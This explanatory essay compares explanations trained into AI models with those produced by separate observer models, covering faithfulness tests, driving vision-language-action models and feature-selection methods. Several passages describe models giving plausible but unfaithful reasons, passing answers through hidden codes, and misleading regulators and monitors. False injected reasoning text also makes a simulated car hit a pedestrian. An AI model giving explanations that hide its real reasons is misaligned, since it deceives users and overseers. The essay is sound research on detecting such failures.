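# Explanations trained into a model and explanations from an observer model: which stay faithful, and at what cost

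## Two ways to get explanations from a model, and what makes one faithful

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. No programmer chose these numbers and nobody can read them as a list of rules, so a network that refuses a loan or flags a medical scan gives no reason for its answer. Engineers who want a reason in plain words can either train the network to produce explanations along with its answers, or train a second network to examine the first one's internal workings and describe them.

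Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The first list encodes the input, such as an image or a sentence, and the last encodes the output. The lists in between are the network's activations. They change with the input and contain the network's intermediate results, but without labels that a person could read.

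Training sets a network's weights using a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of the desired ones. Over many examples, the training procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training does not directly optimize anything that does not affect the loss.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller set of examples, to add a skill or change a behavior. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This doesn't require a correct answer for the network to copy. If the score is human approval, the network becomes more likely to produce whatever people approve of.

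### The two designs and their objectives

Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering*, compare two designs on truthfulness, the requirement that an explanation match what actually happens inside the model. In the first, the explanation is part of the model, which is trained to produce both satisfactory answers and satisfactory explanations. They expect the explanation to remain truthful because it is "tied into the working of the model". In the second, an observer takes values from different layers of the original model and builds an explanation from them. They warn that an observer may learn to give good-sounding explanations without fully capturing the underlying process, either by accident or because somebody wants to get a system past a regulator. They call for rigorous testing of observers before anyone trusts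 them, but give no such warning about the built-in design. They provide no measurements to support either view.

The model whose decisions need explaining is the target model. A built-in explanation comes from the target itself, which has been through training to give it. An observer model is separate. It may even start as a copy of the target, so long as the target itself stays unchanged. Written as objectives, with θ for the target's weights and φ for the observer's, the designs look like this:

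Built-in: choose θ to minimise task loss(θ) + λ × explanation loss(θ)

Observer: choose φ to minimise explanation loss(φ), with θ held fixed

λ sets how much the explanation counts in training. When λ is zero, the target is an ordinary model with no training in explanation. As λ grows, training favors better explanations even if the answers get worse. Because θ appears in both terms, the built-in design changes the model it is supposed to explain. The observer design keeps the target frozen, so explaining its decisions doesn't change them.

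*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is an early example of the built-in objective in a language system. The researchers collected human-written explanations for a dataset of some 570,000 sentence pairs, in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They jointly trained a shared sentence encoder, a classifier that chose the label and a text generator that wrote the explanation. The training loss was α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss, and they settled on α = 0.6, which amounts to a λ of about 0.67 in the formula above. Label accuracy was 83.96%, almost the same as the 84.01% for the same network without explanations. But when the researchers graded the explanations for 80 test pairs that the network had labelled correctly, they marked only 34.68% as correct. They had tuned the system for label accuracy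 alone, so this is probably not the best available trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality.

### The car that stops for rain

The survey illustrates its warning with a self-driving car. A driving model turns camera images into steering and acceleration. An observer receives the image, the driving model's intermediate values and the resulting action, then outputs a sentence about why the car acted. Suppose the driving model is faulty and stops whenever it rains. Passengers expect a car to stop for a red light but not for rain, so they will prefer to read that the light was red. If training favours explanations that users like, the observer can learn to output "red light" whatever the driving model is doing.

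In an invented example, a car stops 100 times, always in the rain and at a red light. In dry weather, it would usually drive through a red light. Two observers explain every stop, and passengers mark each explanation as satisfying or not. Engineers then run a counterfactual test by replaying each scene with the factor named in the explanation changed. If the explanation is right, the car should now drive on.

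| Invented counts, out of 100 stops | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation given | red light | rain |
| Explanations that satisfy passengers | 92 | 15 |
| Change made in the replay | light green, rain kept | rain gone, light kept red |
| Replays in which the car drives on | 3 | 95 |

If the explanation loss is the share of explanations that passengers reject, observer A has a loss of 0.08 and observer B a loss of 0.85. The bottom row of the table does not affect the loss, so training will favour A even if the activations that both observers read encode the rain well.

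This problem also applies to explanations trained into the model, though the survey does not extend it that far. If the built-in objective includes the same approval score, the driving network can lower its explanation loss by giving "red light" as the reason for stops that its driving layers base on rain. The objective adds the two losses, but no term compares the stated reason with the real one. Shared weights make it easier for the explanation to draw on the computation behind the decision, but do not ensure that it does.

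The counterfactual test can also mislead when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the car stops for rain and also stops for red lights. In a wet scene with a red light, the car still stops if the engineers only turn the light green or only remove the rain, so both explanations fail the test even though either cause is enough to stop the car. The engineers would have to vary the two factors together to find this out.

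Users sometimes prefer an explanation from a model that didn't produce the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with AI answers of which half were wrong. One group also saw the reasoning trace that the answering model, DeepSeek R1, had generated before its answer. Another group saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Participants rated the argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the trace in 56.5%, although V3 had played no part in reaching those answers. People can therefore find an explanation satisfying even when its source had no view of the process it describes. V3 hadn't read R1's activations, so it was not an observer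 in the full sense, and the study did not test whether either text was faithful to R1's computation. V3's arguments raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58%, though with 25 people in each group the second difference is too small to be reliable.

### Faithful, plausible, and two kinds of faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's output. In the car example, "red light" is plausible but unfaithful. The paper says that when text generators learn from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. This applies to the e-SNLI explanations, because the annotators wrote down why a label was right without knowing why any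 network would choose it.

They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also argue that methods called "inherently interpretable" need the same tests as any other method, which is directly relevant to the more trusting half of the survey's view. Since every explanation simplifies, they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and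 on which inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) further divides faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process. It has causal faithfulness if the prediction also depends on it, which is possible only if the model produces the explanation before it decides. An observer's explanations of a frozen target model cannot be causally faithful, because the target never receives them, but they can still describe the target correctly.

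For built-in explanations, it matters whether the explanation comes before the label. Camburu and colleagues also built a version in which one network wrote an explanation of the sentence pair and another chose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to between 81.59% and 81.71%, depending on the explanation network, while the share of correct explanations rose to as much as 64.27%. This design ties the label to the explanation much more firmly than a shared loss does, because the second network sees only the explanation. Siegel and colleagues warn, however, that a model may still come to use words differently from its human readers, through gradual drift or as a hidden code. The answer would then depend on the explanation but not on its apparent meaning. Leakage is the general term for information about the answer that passes through an explanation outside its stated meaning.

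### Testing explanations on changed inputs

Nobody can look up a network's true reasons, so most tests of whether an explanation is faithful change the input and check how the model responds. In a test that Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, the tester inserts a word, and if the model's answer changes, its new explanation should mention that word. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a carriage is pulled by four horses, and the model must judge the statement that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B at first put 75% of its probability on "neutral". When the word "joyous" was added to describe the horses, it put 94.4% on "contradiction" and explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The explanation passes the test despite its poor logic, because it mentions the word that changed the answer.

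However, an explanation that copies out the entire input always passes this test. Siegel and colleagues so measure, over many insertions, how strongly the shift in the model's probabilities correlates with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. On a set of commonsense questions, the same Llama model failed the original test in 24.1% of cases, its lowest rate on any of three tasks. But the correlation was only 0.083, because the explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not they mattered. On the e-SNLI sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.411.

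Another approach tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly must be hard to find too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not. Precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual outputs, excluding cases where the explanation does not imply an answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 76.8% and 83.9% on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. The objection to human ratings does not apply to this test, because people predict the model's answers instead of judging the quality of its explanations.

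Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), while the raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388 with one another. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on human approval may not improve precision. The survey raises the same concern about observer models, but this evidence comes from models explaining themselves.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, refined the test by having other language models predict the target's answer with and without its explanation, and by counting only the improvement:

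normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has closed 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 0.3. Subtracting the 70% baseline keeps the explanation from getting credit for answers the predictor could have guessed without it. The researchers took their changed inputs from real records, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two features, to avoid the odd cases that artificial edits create. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, more than explanations from outside models did. But between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

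A score of this kind depends on the whole set-up, not only on the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and model judges predict answers. They raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but raised it by only about 15 for a stronger judge, which could already guess much of the behaviour unaided. The changed questions on which explanations helped most also differed between judges.

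Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise deeper objections to tests that change the input. A language model may keep predicting a sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expressed it, because the model falls back on stored knowledge. It may also change its answer because a comma is missing, or refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural. They also note that asking a model to explain itself can alter its decision. An observer model avoids this last problem because the target model is frozen and decides as it would without the observer.

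Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. Some critics argue that they show only self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, because they don't check whether the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input shifts the model's probabilities, the tester has learned something real about how the model decides, and can fairly ask whether the explanation reflects it. That seems right, but only for the factors that testers thought to change. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) trained models to do better on one faithfulness test of their step-by-step reasoning, but the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. She concludes that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable.

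### Where the two designs belong

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) sorts explanation methods into two established groups, intrinsic and post-hoc, and three emerging ones. Intrinsic methods constrain the model's architecture so that the constraint itself is the explanation. In a decision tree, for example, the path through the branches is the reason for the result. Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, using either an algorithm or an auxiliary model. An observer of a frozen target model is a post-hoc method that uses an auxiliary model.

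The emerging groups all train the predictor with explanation in mind. In the group called learn-to-faithfully-explain, an explainer typically selects parts of the input and the predictor learns to decide from that selection. Faithfulness-measurable models learn to cope with incomplete inputs, so removing a supposedly important word fairly tests whether that word mattered. Self-explaining models output a prediction and an explanation of it, and Gomes and colleagues' built-in design is closest to these.

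According to Madsen and colleagues, a self-explaining model has one advantage. Because the same weights produce the prediction and the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on all of the logic behind the decision. They still consider the approach potentially dangerous, since the model learns from explanations written by people who cannot see inside it, and in 2024 they knew of no method that made self-explanations faithful. The later results of Mayne and colleagues weaken this criticism but do not refute it, because the explanations they studied close at most a third of the gap.

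The path through a decision tree shows exactly how the tree reached its output, and a predictor that receives only selected words cannot use the words left out. An explainer that shares weights with the predictor has no such guarantee of faithfulness, nor does one that reads the predictor's activations. With either kind of explainer, a car could stop for rain and the explanation could cite a red light, without increasing the training loss. The survey's preference for built-in explanations therefore depends on a link between the explanation and the model's computation, which the survey assumes but does not specify.

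## Driving networks that describe why they act

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, attached a text generator to a controller, a network trained to match the behaviour of human drivers. The controller receives dashcam frames and the car's recent motion, and predicts an acceleration and a change of course. The generator then produces a sentence that describes the action ("the car stops") and explains it ("because the light is red").

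The controller's first layers divide the view into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and encode each region as 64 numbers. An attention map gives each region a weight, and the weights add up to one. The controller multiplies each region's numbers by its weight and sums the results, so a region with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the driving commands. The map can be drawn over the image to show which parts of the scene the controller gave the most weight.

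People find a map easier to read when it concentrates on a few regions, so the researchers penalised spread-out weights while training the controller. This made its driving less accurate, raising the average acceleration error from 2.29 m/s² without the penalty to 2.68 at a penalty strength of 100 and 5.02 at 1,000.

The researchers trained the controller first, froze it, and then trained the generator, although their paper gives a single formula that adds up the driving loss, the text loss and a loss for mismatched attention, as if the two were trained together. The generator is therefore an observer model. The drop in driving accuracy came from making the controller's attention map readable, before the generator was trained.

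### Three ways to direct the text generator

Kim and colleagues built three versions of the generator. Under strong alignment, it has no map of its own and works from the image regions as the controller weighted them. Under weak alignment, it has its own map, and a penalty pulls that map towards the controller's:

alignment penalty = λ × Σ c × log(c ÷ g)

Here c and g are the weights that the controller and the generator, respectively, give a region, and the sum runs over all regions. Suppose there were only two regions, and the controller put 0.8 on a traffic light and 0.2 on the road. The sum would be 0, meaning no penalty, if the generator used the same weights, and 0.83 if it reversed them. The third version has its own map and no penalty, and the researchers call its output rationalisation. It still receives the controller's predicted commands and image encoding, so it lacks only the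 guidance on where to look.

To train the generator, the team collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset, or BDD-X. It covers 77 hours of driving in 6,984 videos, with more than 26,000 annotated actions. Paid annotators who knew US driving rules imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, describes a successor, BDD-OIA, which takes complicated scenes from BDD-X and adds explanations about the objects that influence the decision.

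The automatic score in the table, CIDEr-D, measures how closely an explanation's wording matches a human annotator's. For the human scores, three judges rated the output for 250 video intervals, and an output counted as correct if at least two judges accepted it.

| Version | Penalty on spread-out maps | CIDEr-D, explanations | Explanations judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
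| Rationalisation (own map, free) | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment (controller's map) | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment (own map, pulled) | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

The automatic scores favour alignment, but the rows also differ in how concentrated the controller's map was. When the penalty controlling that concentration was zero for all versions, rationalisation scored 61.99, strong alignment 62.24 and weak alignment 64.19, so alignment alone accounts for only a small part of the gain. In the human scores, weak alignment beat rationalisation by five explanations out of 250 and strong alignment trailed rationalisation by four, differences that could easily be chance.

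### What a shared map proves

The alignment penalty compares two maps and does not involve the words, so a generator can weight the right region and still name the wrong thing in it. This is weaker than the effect described by Gomes and colleagues, whose survey includes this system among its examples. They write that the penalty makes explanations refer to the features that were salient to the controller. In the survey's example of a car that stops for rain, the rain covers the whole picture, including the part with the traffic light, so a map centred on the light would fit "the light is red" and "it is raining" equally well.

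Alignment affects what the generator writes. In one clip, the controller's map covered a vehicle in front, and the aligned versions explained that the car in front was moving slowly. The free version missed the vehicle and explained that the car was turning right. But Kim and colleagues point out that some heavily weighted regions may have no effect on the controller's output. Earlier work removed such regions by checking each one's effect, which cut the highlighted area by about 60%, but Kim and colleagues left this step for future research. They also did not test whether changing the cause named in an explanation changed the controller's commands.

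The human judges were therefore rating plausibility. They decided whether a sentence was correct for a clip recorded while a person was driving, so a sentence giving the human driver's likely reason would pass even if the controller had predicted the same braking for some other reason. The automatic score has the same weakness, because its reference texts are also guesses about human drivers. Kim and colleagues call the annotations rationalisations, say that nobody can obtain a true record of the controller's reasons, and conclude that alignment improves plausibility "from a human perspective".

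Their check on the annotators shows that an explanation can seem plausible even if it was written about a different scene. When two annotators described an action in identical words, their explanations scored 200.72 against each other on CIDEr, a metric closely related to the one in the table. An explanation taken from a different video with the same action description still scored 136.72. Much of the match with human explanations therefore comes from knowing what the car did, and all three generators received the controller's commands.

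### Reasons written before the path

By 2025, many researchers were building the explanation into the driving model itself. A vision-language-action model is a language model that takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some of these models produce the text and the path from shared visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Others generate the text first and then use it in planning.

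*Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A language model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short account of the driving decision and its causes. A separate decoder then produces the path as 64 points covering roughly the next six seconds. The decoder reads the language model's activations for the text, the images and the motion. The reasoning can therefore influence the path, but information from the cameras can also reach the path without passing through the reasoning.

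Nvidia trained the language model jointly on text and a coded version of the path. The path decoder learned from the language model's activations without changing them. Human annotators or a language model such as GPT-5 wrote explanations for the 700,000 video segments in the training set. The labelling procedure allowed only causes visible in the two seconds before a decision, so that no explanation would cite a later event. It used the six seconds after the decision to identify what the driver had decided.

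As in BDD-X, these explanations are still outsiders' reconstructions of why a human drove a certain way. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), which describes another driving model, also infers reasons from recorded paths and acknowledges that the same motion can have different causes.

Writing out reasons slows planning. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per plan, including 70 for reasoning, while a version that produced only a path took 29. But reasoning reduced the average path error on difficult scenes from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, and the share of simulated drives that left the road from 17% to 11%. Some developers try to keep such benefits without writing out the reasons. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reasons in the same action codes that it uses for its final path, so its reasoning contains no sentences that passengers could read.

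### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

Nvidia found that training on text and path together did not guarantee that the two would match, so it added reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency. A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and extracts the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they do not or the program cannot interpret the text. A large reasoning model provides a separate reward by grading the text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. Nvidia tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion weights.

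| Training | Path error (metres) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning grade | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the text raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but its agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. This is evidence against the idea that an explanation stays truthful simply because it comes from the model that makes the decision. Adding the agreement reward reversed the drop and also reduced the path error, so in this experiment improving agreement did not make the driving less accurate.

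The reward depends only on the action described in the text, not the stated cause, so a car that brakes for rain still gets the full reward if its text says it braked for a red light.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why even a broader check couldn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. If the reasoning produced the path, the scene description would follow from the images, the justification from the description, the decision from the justification and the path from the decision. A step that doesn't follow is evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. But even if every step follows, the model may have computed the path some other way and produced matching text alongside it.

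They trained a second model to check these links and used its verdicts as a reward. On German driving data, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% after training for path accuracy alone, but the average path error was about 4% higher. They then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, a difference of about two scenes.

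### Changing the text to see whether the car responds

To find out whether the reasoning affects the path, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this in a driving simulator. They first measured how often each model's text matched its action, and a model called ORION scored highest, at 74% to 100% across the scenarios. They then took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it into a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.846 metres, so ORION's text affected its path, but not through its meaning.

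Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its own text less often, but the meaning of the text still affected its planned path. On an empty road, inserting a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.346 metres, and inserting one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 metres. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects may be exaggerated, because the Alpamayo models were trained on real footage rather than images like the simulator's.

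The effects in Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker, which the researchers attribute to its lack of reinforcement learning. The public version they tested had not gone through the reward training that Nvidia reports, so the result does not show how a model with an agreement score of 0.85 would respond. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, since the researchers say Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

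*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on recordings of real driving. To rule out reactions to wording alone, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning from the effect of each edit. AutoVLA went in the direction its text stated, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. But deleting the text moved its path by 0.45 metres, while negating the stated decision moved it by only 0.016 metres. The path again depended only weakly on the text's meaning, despite the high agreement between them. Alpamayo 1.5 did react to changes in meaning, but the largest effect was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking out its cameras.

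They also edited the images to remove objects that the models' reasoning had named. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the reasoning does draw on the scene, but the new path did not always carry out the new decision. The path can also change when the reasoning does not. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) includes a case in which a small error in the text describing the car's motion sent the planned path badly off course, while the reasoning stayed correct and gave no sign of the problem.

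In the same study by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes. This probably overstates the disagreement, because on a road that bends right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by judging 150 of the model's outputs by hand. They rejected 50 of the texts, 43 for relying on something the images did not support. The path matched the text in 74 of the remaining 100 cases.

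Disagreement between the text and the path can still be a useful warning. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 paths that departed from a sound text to be unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. A monitor could flag such cases without determining whether the text gives the real reason, although the automatic monitors they built also raised many false alarms.

When the car's path depends on the text, a false explanation can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and that it should accelerate while a pedestrian stood near the kerb. The simulated car always stopped when it used its own reasoning, but with the false text it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, and the false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. ORION's looser link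 between text and path would offer some protection against false text, but it makes the model's text a poor guide to why the car brakes.

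## Feature selectors trained together with the predictor

In the driving models, camera information could reach the planned path without passing through the text. Another design prevents this by using two networks. The selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, such as pixels or words, which serve as the explanation. The predictor receives only those features and gives the answer.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built L2X, a system of this kind, to explain a finished model. For each input, they wanted the features with the highest mutual information with the model's output, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about it. Finding these exactly would require the probability of each output given every possible subset of features, which is too much to compute. They therefore trained a stand-in predictor, together with the selector, to imitate the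 finished model from partial inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only if the stand-in gives the true probability of each output given the features it receives.

L2X was attractive for its speed. Once trained, it explains an input in a single pass, while the older methods LIME and Kernel SHAP run the finished model thousands of times per input. The early results also looked good. On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, L2X picked four of 49 patches, and the finished model made the same prediction from those four patches as from the whole image in 95.8% of cases. On film reviews averaging 231 words, people who saw only ten selected words agreed with the model's prediction 84.4% of the time.

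L2X shows a fixed number of features. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary from one input to the next. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that both methods solve essentially the same problem. With φ for the selector's weights and θ for the predictor's, it is:

choose φ and θ to maximise the average of: log p(correct answer | features shown) − λ × number of features shown

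The first term is zero when the predictor gives the correct answer probability 1, and negative otherwise. λ is the penalty for each feature shown, which L2X replaces with a fixed limit on the number of features. In the original L2X, the "correct answer" is the finished model's output. Jethani and colleagues trained on the true labels instead, so the selector and predictor together are the classifier, and the selection is a built-in explanation.

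### Passing the answer through the choice of pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, each black or white at random. The correct answer is "yes" if pixels 3 and 4 have the same colour and "no" if they differ, so pixels 1 and 2 are irrelevant. A useful selection would show pixels 3 and 4. But the selector receives the whole image and can compute the answer itself. It can then show pixel 1 for "yes" and pixel 2 for "no", and the predictor only has to learn which position goes with which answer.

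| Pixels shown | Predictor's accuracy | Objective when λ = 0.1 | Accuracy of a reader who knows the task but not the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 100% | −0.20 | 100% |
| 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" | 100% | −0.10 | 50% |
| 1 for "yes", none for "no" | 100% | −0.05 | 50% |

Training favours the codes because they need fewer pixels. The prediction depends entirely on the selection, since showing pixel 2 instead of pixel 1 turns a "yes" into a "no". A test that swaps or hides the visible pixel would therefore make that pixel look essential. Yet changing its colour has no effect, while changing the colour of pixel 3, which the predictor never receives, reverses the answer. This is a very simple case of leakage, in which the selector reads the hidden pixels and conveys information about them to the predictor through the position it chooses.

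Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective favours such codes in general. If the input determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as there are possible answers, the best solution shows at most one feature per input. The proof counts the possible signals. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Showing one pixel or none gives 785 signals, and the predictor needs only ten. Showing up to two pixels gives more than 300,000, enough to convey fine differences in probability when the answer is uncertain.

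A second proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. In the paper's example, a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can show only the relevant scan, chosen using the troponin value, and the predictor can apply the right rule based on the type of scan. Showing troponin as well would add a penalty of λ without improving the prediction. The scan is part of the reason for the prediction, but the explanation leaves out the troponin value that determined which scan was shown.

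Jethani and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect a network trained to output a small linear formula for each input, because the network could encode the answer in the formula's weights. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that, in models with built-in interpretability, the constraint meant to make the model readable often covers only one part and leaves the rest an ordinary network. When a selector is trained with a predictor, the selector is the unconstrained part, and it can do all the classifying.

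### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

Detecting a code requires a model that has not learned it. An earlier test, ROAR, trains a new predictor on the selected features, but that predictor can learn the same code. L2X instead gives the selected features to a model trained on complete inputs. Because that model was never trained with the selector, the 95.8% agreement L2X reports suggests that the four patches contained real evidence. But an image with most of its patches blanked out is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's outputs are hard to interpret.

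Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator, EVAL-X, that trains on random subsets of each image's features, where each feature independently has a 50% chance of being included. Because the selection doesn't depend on the image, the positions of the included features carry no information about the answer, and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 would appear alone equally often with "yes" and with "no", so EVAL-X would give each answer a probability of one half.

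They then used the same idea to repair the method. In REAL-X, the predictor learns only from random subsets, and the selector learns to choose a few features from which that predictor gets the right answer:

predictor: choose θ to maximise the average of log p(correct answer | random features)

selector: choose φ to maximise the average of log p(correct answer | features shown) − λ × number of features shown, without adjusting θ

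A code is useful only if the predictor learns to decode it. In joint training, each step that makes the selector's choices more regular also gives the predictor a pattern to learn, so the two can develop a code together. In REAL-X, the predictor is never trained on the selector's choices. If the selector shows pixel 1 in the four-pixel example, the predictor still gives each answer a probability of one half, and the objective is −0.69 − 0.10 = −0.79. Showing pixels 3 and 4 scores −0.20, so the useful selection now scores highest. Likewise, in the troponin example, a predictor that sees a scan without the blood value can no longer infer from the selection which rule applies. The two networks can still be trained at the same time, since updating them side by side gave nearly the same results as fully training the predictor first.

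The researchers compared the methods on MNIST, including a control called BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% achieved by a network given the whole image.

| Method | Predictor trained on | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
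|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | selector's choices | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | selector's choices | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | selector's choices | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% by showing a single pixel per image, but EVAL-X's accuracy on those pixels was little better than random guessing among ten digits. The researchers also tried versions of L2X that showed up to 200 pixels, but their rule for choosing settings favored this extreme. BASE-X is a fairer comparison because it differs from REAL-X in the joint training. Its own accuracy was similar to REAL-X's, but EVAL-X's accuracy was about 30 points lower on its selections than on REAL-X's. For REAL-X's selections, accuracy was also seven points lower with EVAL-X than with REAL-X's own predictor, perhaps because the selector had adapted to quirks of the one predictor it trained against.

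The test of the second proof used generated data in which one feature decides which of two formulas produces the answer. REAL-X selected that feature every time on all three datasets, while the joint methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. In theory the joint methods should never select it, but training does not always reach the best solution, and L2X sometimes had room to include it without an added penalty. REAL-X was at most 1.2 percentage points less accurate than INVASE. It also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

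The last experiment used chest X-rays, half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These rankings measure plausibility, but if the selected regions don't contain enough information for an expert, there is reason to suspect that the selection itself encodes the prediction.

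### Selections that still fool the evaluator

Training on random subsets stops the evaluator from learning an arbitrary code, but a selector can also mislead by choosing one-sided evidence. Suppose a film review contains both praise and criticism, and the selector classifies it as positive based on the closing sentence. If it then selects only the word "great" from the opening, EVAL-X will predict "positive", even though the selector's classification wasn't based on that word. REAL-X's selector can do the same, because its objective rewards any features that lead its predictor to the right answer.

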